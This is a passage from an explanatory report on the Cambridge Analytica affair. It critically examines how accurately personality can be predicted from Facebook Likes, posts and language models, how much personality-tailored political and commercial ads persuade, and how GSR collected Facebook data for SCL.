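| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Agreeableness | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Omelianenko's regression gave 0.44 for openness, compared with 0.43 in 2013. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as accurate. He wanted to profile individuals, and 0.44 is indeed poor for that purpose.

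He was right that Likes predict gender (an AUC of 0.94) and age (r = 0.61 by regression and 0.85 by neural network) much better than personality. His result for politics is less convincing, with an AUC of only 0.68. For two groups of equal size, an AUC converts to a correlation of d/√(d² + 4), where d is again the distance between the group averages in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.68 gives a d of 0.66 and a correlation of about 0.31, which is lower than his own result for openness. The 2013 study's AUC of 0.85 for political party converts to 0.59.

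The gap probably arose because many users in his data had no party label. He filled in the missing labels with statistical guesses based on gender, age and personality, so he was partly testing his model against those guesses.

### Posts and income

Cutler and Kulis had posts and personality scores for 84,451 myPersonality users. They fitted a model to 80% of the users, using little more than how often each person used each word, and tested it on the rest. Words predicted personality about as well as Likes did, which suggests that the modest accuracy is not specific to Likes. A much more complicated neural network predicted gender no better than the word counts did.

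Results for other traits followed the pattern of the 2013 study. The model identified gender correctly for 90% of users, compared with 60% for always guessing "female". It distinguished liberals from conservatives 76% of the time, about 12 points better than always guessing the larger group. It explained only 3% of the variance in life satisfaction, the same as Likes had in the 2013 study.

*Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used data from new people recruited through a paid survey panel in 2015. Of the 7,180 who responded, 2,623 passed an attention check and had enough Likes and posts to be included. Likes predicted income with a correlation of 0.27, posts with 0.41, and the two together with 0.43. The new sample makes this better evidence than another analysis of myPersonality would be, although the researchers used that older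 dataset to help compress the new data.

Age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and the typical income in a person's zip code together predicted income equally well, with a correlation of 0.42. Adding Likes left the correlation unchanged, while adding posts raised it to 0.48. For a Big Five questionnaire alone, the correlation was only 0.14.

### How a study can overstate its accuracy

The 2013 researchers tested their model on people whose data they had not used to fit it, which exposes any overfitting to chance patterns in the sample. Two of the studies that Marengo and Montag pooled did not include such a test. These two had only 250 and 537 participants, and they reported the highest correlations for most of the traits, between 0.59 and 0.77.

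Across all the studies, Marengo and Montag found no significant difference in accuracy between those that tested their models on new people and those that did not. This offers only limited reassurance about overfitting, because the second group probably includes models that were not overfitted, such as simple formulas that nobody had fitted to the sample. Some of the correlations in that group were negative, which should not happen when a regression predicts the same people it was fitted to.

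Holding back a test group is not enough if the researchers have already used that group to choose which Likes to include. Suppose eight people have the openness scores below, and liking "Kites" or "Soup" really has nothing to do with openness. A researcher wants to keep the more useful of the two pages, fit a model to the first four people and test it on the last four.

| | Fit 1 | Fit 2 | Fit 3 | Fit 4 | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
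|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Likes "Kites" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Likes "Soup" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A careful researcher chooses a page using only the first four people. Among them, Kites has a correlation of 0.89 with openness and Soup has 0.45, so she keeps Kites. In the test group, the correlation for Kites is 0, which is correct because the page doesn't predict openness.

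A careless researcher compares the pages using all eight people and keeps Soup because it looks better, at 0.67 against 0.45. He then fits the model to the first four people and tests it on the last four, as he should, and gets a correlation of 0.89. This result doesn't show how well the model would predict for new people, because he chose Soup partly for how well it matched the test group's scores, a mistake statisticians call leakage.

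Leakage does the most harm in small samples. If a researcher searches 1,000 pages unrelated to a trait for the one that best matches it in 100 people, chance will typically produce a correlation of about 0.33, roughly the pooled estimate for genuine predictions. With 50,000 people, the best match would reach only about 0.015. Compressing the table of Likes for everyone at once is much less risky than selecting pages this way, because the compression does not use personality scores.

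Trying many versions of a model on the same test group and reporting the best has a similar effect. Omelianenko chose his neural network's settings by comparing accuracy across runs, so its scores are probably a little high. The same thing can happen across a field when dozens of teams look for improvements on one dataset, because some of what they find will be quirks of that dataset. By 2018 the myPersonality website listed 43 publications that used its data, according to Cutler and Kulis.

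Researchers may also publish only their better results. Marengo and Montag looked for the usual sign of this, small studies with unusually high correlations, and found the opposite. This is some evidence that studies weren't published selectively, but it doesn't show whether researchers reported everything they tried.

The abstract of *Towards Automatic Personality Prediction Using Facebook Like Categories* (Bin Tareaf, Berger and colleagues, 2018) reports 81% accuracy in telling emotionally stable people from unstable ones. This figure is hard to check because the results section omits it and reports average errors instead. A small average error doesn't by itself show that the predictions are good, because most people score near the middle and guessing the average for everyone would also produce a small error.

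*Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) cites an earlier claim of 94% accuracy for openness. If that meant placing people on the correct side of the median, the formula used earlier for the 2013 results would require a correlation of 0.98, which is higher than the reliability of the questionnaires themselves. Either the two groups were so unequal in size that always guessing the larger one was nearly right, or information about the correct answers had leaked into the model.

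### Why a campaign might not need personality

Gender and party are easier to predict than personality, partly because researchers can measure them more reliably. A user's stated gender is nearly always the same from one day to the next, unlike a score on a short personality questionnaire.

Political views also affect what people like and write more directly than personality does. Republicans like the pages of Republican politicians, but no page exists for people who score highly on conscientiousness. Cutler and Kulis found the same difference among psychological traits. Their model explained 16.5% of the variance in militarism, an interest in things like the armed forces. That was more than for any Big Five trait except openness, even though the model had about a twentieth as much data for militarism, probably because people interested in the military write about it.

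Research on other platforms also suggests that demographic and political traits are fairly easy to predict. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies and found that models often identified gender correctly at least 80% of the time. Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints*, studied about 91,000 Reddit users. They predicted users' economic views with up to 91% accuracy from activity in non-political forums alone. But all these users had advertised their ideology in a forum for political jokes, so they were probably easier to classify than most voters.

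A campaign mainly wants to know whom someone might vote for and whether they will vote. Predicting personality first is an indirect way to find out. Suppose that openness has a correlation of 0.3 with liberal views. Openness predicted from Likes has a correlation of 0.43 with measured openness, so if Likes revealed politics only through openness, the predicted score would have a correlation with politics of about 0.43 × 0.3, or 0.13. Predicting party directly from the same Likes gives a correlation of 0.59. In practice the openness score would do better than 0.13 because it also picks up political Likes, but it would then be serving as a poor measure of politics itself.

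Cutler and Kulis argue that if Cambridge Analytica had built a model of militarism like theirs, the two words with the most weight would have been "xbox" and "man". Facebook already let advertisers target people by gender and interest in gaming, so a campaign could have reached much the same audience without a psychological model. They acknowledge that other traits may have no obvious substitute. Personality could still help a campaign decide how to word a message, if tailored wording persuades people.

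### Predictions by language models

The methods described so far need training data from people whose personality test scores are known, such as the myPersonality volunteers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can try to predict personality without such data because they have already learned from vast amounts of text.

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, tested two of OpenAI's models on 1,000 myPersonality users. They gave each model 20 of a person's Facebook posts at a time, asked it to rate each trait from 1 to 5, and averaged the ratings over 200 posts. The average correlation with the users' questionnaire scores was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. In earlier research, a model trained on labelled posts had reached 0.37. The language models came fairly close to that without labelled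 examples, though the test again used myPersonality volunteers.

Results on new people have been mixed. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, on interviews in which 518 American adults talked about recent experiences. No correlation for any trait reached 0.30, and only conscientiousness exceeded 0.15. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. The models gave nearly the same scores each time they rated the same person, so random variation in their answers does not explain the low correlations.

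This is a poor result, but it doesn't show what language models can do now. GPT-4.1 Mini was a lightweight model even in 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The questionnaire also had only two statements per trait, which limits how well any prediction could match it. The study does show that a low average error can be misleading. GPT-4.1 Mini's smallest error was for openness, about half a point on a five-point scale, yet its openness scores had almost no relation to people's questionnaire scores.

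*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, is more favorable and encourages psychologists to use language models more widely for assessment. A University of Michigan news article on research of this kind, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, says the researchers compared the AI only with people's self-ratings. They did not test whether the results differed by age, gender or race.

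In the study by Peters and Matz, the models rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, although women and men did not differ significantly on those traits in the questionnaires. The models ranked women against other women about as accurately as they ranked men against other men. But a campaign that targeted everyone who scored above a single cut-off on these traits would still select too many women.

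Labelled data therefore remain useful for finding such errors and improving accuracy. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared several ways of scoring people's written answers. Language models with extra training on labelled examples agreed best with self-ratings, and those without it agreed worst. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, so a campaign cannot rely on a model to flag its own weak predictions.

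Researchers also have new sources of personality labels. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a dataset of about 17 million Reddit comments with personality scores for their writers. A consultancy that accepted somewhat lower accuracy could now skip the survey that Kogan needed to train his model, but it would still need the voters' own posts or messages.

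Chatbot conversations are one possible source of personal information, though they may reveal other details more readily than personality. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested how many of 21 personal attributes a model could infer from a single conversation about mental health. In the most extreme case, the model got 15 right, including demographic, financial and clinical details.

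## Whether messages tailored to personality persuade

Experiments on messages tailored to personality have found small benefits or none, and the choice of message usually matters more than the tailoring. A campaign that had to guess personality from Likes would lose most of any benefit from tailoring, because it would often send people the wrong version.

### The Facebook advertising experiments

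*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), by a team including Matz, Kosinski and Stillwell, is the best-known evidence that tailoring works. The team ran three Facebook advertising campaigns for real products and reported that matching the ads to people's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by what people had liked, but not by personality. The researchers used myPersonality data to find the average personality scores of the people who had each Like, then picked ten Likes from each end of the scale. The list for extraverts included "Making People Laugh", and the list for introverts included "Stargate" and "Computers". A single Like was enough to put someone in an audience, so this method was cruder than the 2013 model, which combined all of a person's Likes.

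The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women over a week. The researchers designed some ads for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both groups. The table shows purchases per 100,000 women reached.

| Audience | Ads for introverts | Ads for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted women | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted women | 11.4 | 14.4 |

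Altogether, matched ads led to 238 purchases among 1.58 million women and mismatched ads to 152 among 1.55 million, or about 15 and 10 per 100,000. That is a 54% increase, or one extra purchase for roughly every 19,000 women who saw a matched ad instead of a mismatched one. The difference still mattered to the retailer, because each purchase cost about £8 in advertising with matched ads and £10 to £16 with mismatched ones.

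In this campaign, 0.33% of the women clicked whether or not the ad matched their personality. This is a little odd, because they saw the ad before they clicked and the retailer's website afterwards. The matched ads may have made women more willing to buy, or they may have reached women who were already more likely to buy.

The 40% figure for clicks comes from the second campaign, which advertised a crossword app to about 84,000 people and matched the ads to openness. About 1.5% of people clicked on matched ads and 1.1% on mismatched ones. Installations were also higher with matched ads, at 0.66% compared with 0.51%, but only people low in openness responded better to the ad meant for them. The table shows the percentage of each audience that installed the app.

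| Audience | Ad for low openness | Ad for high openness |
|---|---|---|
| Low openness | 0.96% | 0.41% |
| High openness | 0.54% | 0.48% |

The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to people who liked similar games, a group that leaned towards introversion. The company's usual ad emphasised "intense action", while the tailored one presented the puzzle as a way to wind down after a hard day. The tailored ad had a slightly higher installation rate, 0.37% against 0.32%. But the main comparison had no extraverted audience, so the tailored ad may have worked better regardless of personality. Further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggested that this was not the whole explanation.

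### Tailored ads against the best single ad

Comparing matched with mismatched ads exaggerates the benefit of tailoring, because no sensible advertiser would deliberately send people the mismatched ad. The realistic alternative to tailoring is to send everyone whichever of the two ads works better overall.

In the beauty campaign, the ads for introverts did better overall. If the two audiences were the same size, showing those ads to everyone would bring 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, the average of 15.9 among introverts and 11.4 among extraverts. Tailoring would raise the extraverts' rate to 14.4 and the average to 15.1. The gain from tailoring is therefore about 11%, not 54%. All of it comes from the extraverts, who made 117 purchases after matched ads and 90 after mismatched ones. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a difference in rates at least that large about 9% of the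 time.

For the crossword app, the ad designed for people low in openness did better with both audiences. Sending it to everyone would give an installation rate of 0.75%, compared with 0.72% for tailoring the ads. An advertiser would not know in advance which ad was better, but could find out with a small trial that used no personality scores.

### Whether Facebook's delivery system produced the result

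These calculations assume that the campaign figures measure the effect of the ads. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that they might not, because Facebook did not assign people to the ads at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's system selects which members of it see each ad, favoring those likely to respond. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people.

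This could create a false effect even if neither ad influenced anyone. Suppose that frequent online shoppers buy at a rate of 50 per 100,000 and everyone else buys at a rate of 5. If frequent shoppers make up 22% of the women who see matched ads but 11% of those who see mismatched ads, the purchase rates will be about 15 and 10 per 100,000, which is the difference Matz and colleagues observed.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but considered them unlikely to explain these results. The experiment's design gives them some support, because each set of ads counted as matched with one audience and mismatched with the other. A set that reached better customers in both audiences would not have produced the pattern. Facebook would have had to find better customers specifically when an ad matched its audience, though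 a system that looks for likely buyers separately for each ad and audience might do this.

*Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (American Marketing Association, 2025) strengthens this objection. It reports that simulations and a real campaign show that the tests platforms offer for comparing ads do not support the same conclusions as randomized experiments. It still recommends the platforms' tests for predicting which ad will perform best on the same platform under the same settings. By that standard, the 2017 results are useful to an advertiser planning a similar campaign, but are weak evidence about the psychology of persuasion.

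Even perfect randomization would not have shown whether an ad worked because it matched people's personality. People who like "Stargate" and "Computers" probably share interests as well as a tendency towards introversion, and an ad could appeal to those interests instead.

### How much political advertisements persuade

Selling an app is different from changing a political opinion. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested political targeting in 2022, as MIT News reported in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first showed more than 23,000 people video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income, and recorded which ads worked best for which kinds of people. They then tested another 5,000 participants. Some saw ads chosen for them by a model trained on the earlier results, while others saw the ad that had worked best overall, a random ad,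 or no ad.

Choosing ads by one attribute of the viewer, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. Using two to four attributes brought no further benefit. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

This is good evidence that political targeting can work, because it compares targeting with the best single ad. But it gives little support to psychological targeting. Campaigns can often learn a voter's party from public records or by asking. The researchers also used data to find which ad suited which group, whereas psychological targeting usually starts from a theory about what introverts or open people want to hear.

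During the 2018 and 2020 elections, Democratic and other left-leaning groups commissioned randomized tests of 617 ordinary political ads. The average ad moved people's stated vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the state and congressional races of 2018, 1.2 points in those of 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. People stated their choice immediately after watching the ad, so the effect on an actual election would be much smaller.

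Some ads worked considerably better than others. The standard deviation of their true effects was roughly half the average effect, or 0.3 points in the presidential race. But an ad's tone, emotion or choice of speaker barely predicted how well it would work, and features that helped in 2018 did not help in 2020. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* describes research in which political professionals were no better than the public at picking the most persuasive messages. A campaign with money to spend would probably gain more from testing its ads than from profiling voters.

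Choosing who sees a message can also matter, even if the message itself isn't tailored. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that studies of average effects can miss larger effects on particular groups, and cites a field experiment in which a social media campaign had no effect on average but did affect some subgroups. This is a fair criticism of studies that report only averages. But to choose who sees a message, a campaign also needs to know people's politics more than their personality.

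### Political ads matched to openness

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested whether political ads are more persuasive when they match a person's openness. They took ten political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK and used a language model to score how much each ad's text would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated each ad's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and completed an openness questionnaire. The researchers then calculated the difference between each person's openness and each ad's score, in standard deviations.

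People found an ad less persuasive the further it was from their own level of openness. Each standard deviation of distance lowered the rating by 0.07 points in a first study of 440 people and by 0.08 in a second of about 800. The researchers then had two older OpenAI models, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, rewrite ads for people high in openness and for people low in it. The effect fell to 0.03 points with ChatGPT's versions and to 0.01 with GPT-3's, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

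The smaller figures may be closer to the effect of matching a message's style to personality. The original ads differed in subject as well as style, and people high in openness tend to be more liberal, so some of them may have preferred the "open" ads because they agreed with what the ads said. Two versions of the same ad differ much less in subject.

Simchon and colleagues call the effects "rather small" but argue that they could matter in a close election. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. The simulation counts people as persuaded when their rating of an ad rises past the midpoint of the scale, which is much less than changing their vote. Stafford reanalyzed the paper's data and found that ratings varied far more from ad to ad than between matched and mismatched ads, and even more from person to person.

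Three further studies, with 432 to 669 participants each, tested whether a warning makes targeted ads less persuasive. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, recruited people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness. Each person rated ten ads that matched their personality and five that did not. Before five of the matching ads, a popup warned that the ad might be targeted at them. The table shows the average ratings.

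| Study | Not matched | Matched | Matched, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

Matched ads scored about 0.15 to 0.2 points higher. All the averages are below 3, so even the matched ads did not impress people much. Using people from both ends of the scale probably made the effect larger than it would be for a typical voter. The researchers also knew each person's openness from a questionnaire, whereas a campaign would usually have to guess it.

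Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings had no meaningful effect, but their results show only that this kind of warning leaves most of the advantage of matched ads in place. They treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as practically zero, although 0.126 points is more than half the advantage in every study. In the last study, the warning lowered ratings by 0.063 points, which is over a third of the advantage and just statistically significant.

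In both sets of studies, participants rated how persuasive an ad seemed, not whether it changed their minds. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions. The ratings are therefore a reasonable first indication, but researchers need to measure opinions to say how many people an ad would persuade.

### Messages written by language models

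Language models make tailoring cheap, because a campaign no longer has to pay someone to write every version. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. GPT-4 wrote short messages on four political issues. Some participants read a message tailored to their own answers about their politics and background, others read one tailored to incorrect details, and a third group read the best case GPT-4 could make without any personal details. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

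| Issue | Not tailored | Tailored correctly | Tailored incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, tailoring did not make messages more persuasive. The difference between untailored and correctly tailored messages could easily be due to chance, but messages tailored to the wrong details about a person were clearly less persuasive than untailored ones. Giving GPT-4 more details, up to nine, made no significant difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes about groups, or that the arguments with the broadest appeal were the most persuasive on these issues.

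Teeny and Matz objected that the experiment had used simple demographic facts, while their own research used richer psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, age, race and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually get this information. They agreed that other models or methods might produce a benefit. The experiment tested the kind of data most campaigns would use, but it did not test personality.

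*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, which Matz worked on, includes a study in which people rated iPhone ads written by AI for different personalities. For each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion, people said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted ad. The figure for openness was $19, which was not quite statistically significant. Participants did not have to pay the prices they named, so they were free to name any amount.

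Tailoring might work better in conversation, since a chatbot can respond to what someone says. Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds of a change of opinion were 81.7% higher than in debates between people, according to Carrella and colleagues' summary of an early version of the study. If 30 in 100 people would change their minds after debating a person, about 44 in 100 would after debating GPT-4 with this information. GPT-4's advantage was significantly smaller without the information, though it still did better than people. This is some of the strongest evidence for tailoring, but the study was small, with about 300 people in each comparison.

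In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no advantage from tailoring messages in two experiments with about 1,800 people each. GPT-4 tried to change people's views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. It sent some people one generic message and others one tailored message. It held a six-turn conversation with the rest, either arguing its case directly or drawing out their own reasons for changing their minds.

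All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly better than the generic message. The researchers had expected the generic message to be least effective and the conversation about people's own reasons to be most effective. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points, so tailoring might still have had a smaller benefit.

Much larger experiments on conversations with AI had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalizing its arguments had a much smaller effect.

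*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that, on average, language models and people were almost equally persuasive. The standardized difference was 0.02, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. Results varied widely between studies, and only one of the 12 comparisons involved personalized messages. In the largest study, more than 8,000 people took part in two experiments on political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no personal information about them. The average shows that a model could match human persuaders without tailoring its messages. It is weaker evidence about current models, since the pooled studies used GPT-3, GPT-4 and versions of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced.

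Most of these experiments took place in the United States or Britain. *AI meets politics* (2026) covers 15 countries and compares AI-written messages targeted by political orientation, age and personality. The comparison is useful because a campaign can usually choose among the three, and personality is the hardest to find out.

### What the pooled studies show

Meta-analyses of tailoring reach different conclusions, largely because they pool different kinds of study. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 702 experimental tests in which matching a message to people's motivations correlated with persuasion at 0.17 on average. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) pooled 53 experiments and found that personalized ads generally affected attitudes and intentions more than generic ones did. People found the personalized ads more relevant, which explained much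 of the difference.

Relevance is much broader than personality. An ad for running shoes is relevant to someone who has been looking at running shoes, whether or not that person is an extravert. People also often intend to buy something or to vote and then do not.

In *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) conducted a meta-analysis of 41 studies from marketing, psychology and computer science. They concluded that digital data predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, and that messages tailored to personality have negligible effects on behavior.

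The 5% is well below earlier estimates, such as Marengo and Montag's 12%. Perla and colleagues found serious problems with methods throughout the research, and report that a study's rigor affected its accuracy more than the type of model or data did. This fits the earlier examples of leakage and of small studies with implausibly good results. When Perla and colleagues controlled for flaws in design and evaluation, the combined effect of prediction and tailoring approached zero.

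This is the most relevant pooled estimate for judging what Cambridge Analytica offered, because it covers the whole process rather than half of it. A negligible average effect on behavior does not rule out a benefit for a particular product or audience, and a very small effect could still be worth money to a company advertising to millions of people. The beauty campaign is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the pessimistic view, because it measured actual purchases, but the doubts about Facebook's delivery system apply directly to it.

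### From a prediction to a persuaded voter

Tailoring messages to personality predicted from Likes has little effect because the predictions are often wrong. If Likes predict 5% of the variance in a trait, the correlation is √0.05, or about 0.22. A model with that correlation puts about 57% of people on the correct side of the median and 43% on the wrong side.

Suppose a campaign has one message for each side. A correct match adds an amount *e* to the effect of an average message, and a mismatch subtracts the same amount. The average gain is then

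0.57*e* − 0.43*e* = 0.14*e*

The campaign gets 14% of the gain it would get if it knew everyone's personality. The table shows the same calculation for more optimistic estimates of accuracy.

| Source of the estimate | Correlation | On the correct side | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perla and colleagues, pooled | 0.22 | 57% | 14% |
| Marengo and Montag, pooled | 0.34 | 61% | 22% |
| 2013 study, openness | 0.43 | 64% | 28% |
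| Youyou and colleagues, average of five traits | 0.56 | 69% | 38% |

Even under the most favorable estimate of how accurately personality can be predicted, a campaign would lose more than 60% of the gain from matching ads to personality. Suppose, generously, that an ordinary ad persuades 1,000 of every 100,000 people who see it, a correctly matched ad persuades 1,500, and a mismatched one persuades 500. With perfect knowledge of personality, the campaign would persuade 500 more people than with the ordinary ad. With a correlation of 0.22 between predicted and actual personality, it would persuade only about 72 more. In the 2020 presidential tests, choosing an ad one standard deviation better than average would have persuaded about 300 more.

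The result depends on how voters respond to matched and mismatched messages. If people with stronger traits respond more to a matched message, the campaign does somewhat better, because it also classifies those people more accurately. If their response is proportional to the strength of the trait, the campaign keeps a share of the gain equal to the correlation, or 22%. If a mismatch does no harm, the campaign keeps 57% of *e*, but it would keep 50% by choosing each voter's message with a coin toss, so the prediction adds only 7 percentage points.

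A campaign could also tailor messages only for people with extreme predictions. With a correlation of 0.22, someone whose predicted openness is two standard deviations above the average prediction has about a 68% chance of being above the median. The campaign would keep about 35% of the gain for such people. But only about one person in 22 has a prediction that far from the average in either direction, so everyone else would get the ordinary message.

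Tailoring can even make a campaign less persuasive if both correctly and incorrectly tailored messages work less well than a generic one. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points on average, incorrectly tailored ones by 3.1, and the untailored message by 6.2. A campaign that chose correctly 57% of the time would move opinion by about 4.1 points, less than if it sent everyone the untailored message. The experiment used demographic and political details, not personality, so this only illustrates the risk of relying on poor predictions.

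The same arithmetic raises another doubt about the beauty campaign. Matz and colleagues used Likes to choose the audiences, so their results already include any mistakes about who was extraverted. The purchase rates for matched and mismatched ads were about 21% above and below their average. If Likes had correctly classified only 57% of the women, that 21% would be just 14% of the effect with every woman classified correctly. The full effect would then be about 150% of the average purchase rate, which is impossible because mismatched ads would have to sell fewer than zero products.

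The Likes must therefore have been more accurate than that, which is plausible because the researchers chose the most extreme ones. But even if the Likes classified 69% of the women correctly, a truly matched ad would have to sell more than three times as much as a mismatched one. A change of wording and pictures is unlikely to have done this through extraversion alone. The women's other shared interests, or Facebook's choice of who saw each ad, probably account for part of the difference.

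## What documents, testimony and seized computers show

Investigators established in some detail how GSR collected Facebook data and sold personality scores to SCL. They learned much less about what SCL did with the scores. Canadian regulators found that a contractor used them in work for American campaigns, but the ICO (2020) could not tell which data was used in which campaign. None of these regulators measured any effect on voters.

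The evidence varies in quality. The ICO searched SCL's computers, but some were damaged or encrypted. *Opinion of the Commission*, which Phillips wrote for the FTC, accepted the agency's own allegations because Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, never answered them, so its findings are untested. Kogan, Wylie and Nix contradict one another, and each had a reputation to protect.

### From a first meeting to a contract

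A Cambridge doctoral student who worked part-time for SCL introduced Kogan to Wylie in January or February 2014. Kogan said in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that SCL at first wanted help designing surveys. It was already interested in personality and was thinking of measuring it by phoning people and asking them ten questions. SCL's director of analytics told the university in June 2014 that Kogan had suggested predicting personality from social media. Kogan largely confirmed this when he told the committee that he and two members of the Psychometrics Centre had come up with the idea of collecting Facebook data.

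The two were Stillwell and Kosinski. Kogan had introduced SCL to Stillwell so they could discuss the myPersonality data. According to Kogan, Stillwell spent a few months considering whether to sell the data, then refused because he had told his users it was for academic research.

The talks continued after this refusal. According to Kogan, the three academics proposed that GSR collect new data and run them through the centre's existing prediction model. Wylie had mentioned a budget of about $2 million, and Kogan considered giving the centre $500,000. When SCL cut the budget to the cost of collecting the data, he suggested $100,000 instead. The centre refused, and SCL told him to leave the centre out.

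If Kogan's account is right, Stillwell refused to sell the data on principle, but the plan to sell predictions failed over money. Kogan is not a neutral witness, since the centre's director, John Rust, had complained to the university about him. But the ICO gave Kogan's account some support in July 2018, when it reported that the others at the centre had "decided not to participate on the terms involved".

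On 6 May 2014 Kogan asked Facebook to extend his app's access to user data beyond May 2015, when the grace period for older apps would end. He said he wanted the data for research and used his Cambridge credentials, although he had been talking to SCL for months. Facebook refused the next day because the request would breach its terms, but it did not withdraw the access the app already had.

Kogan incorporated GSR on 29 May with Joseph Chancellor, a researcher in his laboratory, and GSR signed a contract with SCL Elections on 4 June. According to Phillips, GSR agreed to collect Facebook data on people in 11 states, score their personalities, match them to voter records supplied by SCL, and return the combined records. GSR kept the original data and gave SCL a licence to use the scores. SCL paid only the costs at this stage, and Kogan told MPs that he "was rewarded with data".

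### How GSR collected the data

Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that GSR paid for its participants. Many people believed it had released a quiz that spread from friend to friend on Facebook, but he said such quizzes are hard to make popular. After a small trial showed that Facebook profiles could be matched with voter records, the American survey company Qualtrics recruited people in four rounds during the summer of 2014, and each participant received a few dollars. Kogan put the total cost at about $800,000, while Phillips says it was more than $500,000.

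During the survey, the app asked for access to the participant's Facebook data. At first, half of the participants refused. Cambridge Analytica, Nix and Kogan then added a promise that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". Phillips found this false, because the app collected each participant's Facebook User ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile.

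The app's terms allowed GSR to sell the data. They described the project as research into psychology and online behaviour and did not mention politics. Kogan said Wylie had supplied the terms and that, looking back, he himself should have insisted on naming politics as a use.

The app also used the friend permission to collect the names, birth dates, locations and Likes of participants' friends. If SCL spent $800,000 on participants and eventually received 30 million profiles, each profile cost less than three cents, not counting a later payment of £230,000.

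SCL added survey questions about national security, which interested one of its American clients. Other questions covered how often people voted, whether they stuck to one party and what they thought about controversial issues. Nix approved payments, reviewed questions and asked for particular data.

### Why the published numbers differ

Reports of the affair give many different totals, mainly because they count different groups of people.

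| Number | Whom it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 to 270,000 | People in the US who authorised the app | Phillips |
| About 300,000 | App users worldwide | ICO, 2020 |
| Up to about 320,000 | App users | ICO, July 2018 |
| 2.1 million | Voters in the first four batches, autumn 2014 | ICO, 2020 |
| About 30 million | Americans whose profiles SCL eventually received | ICO, 2020 |
| 50 to 65 million | Friends whose data the app collected | Phillips |
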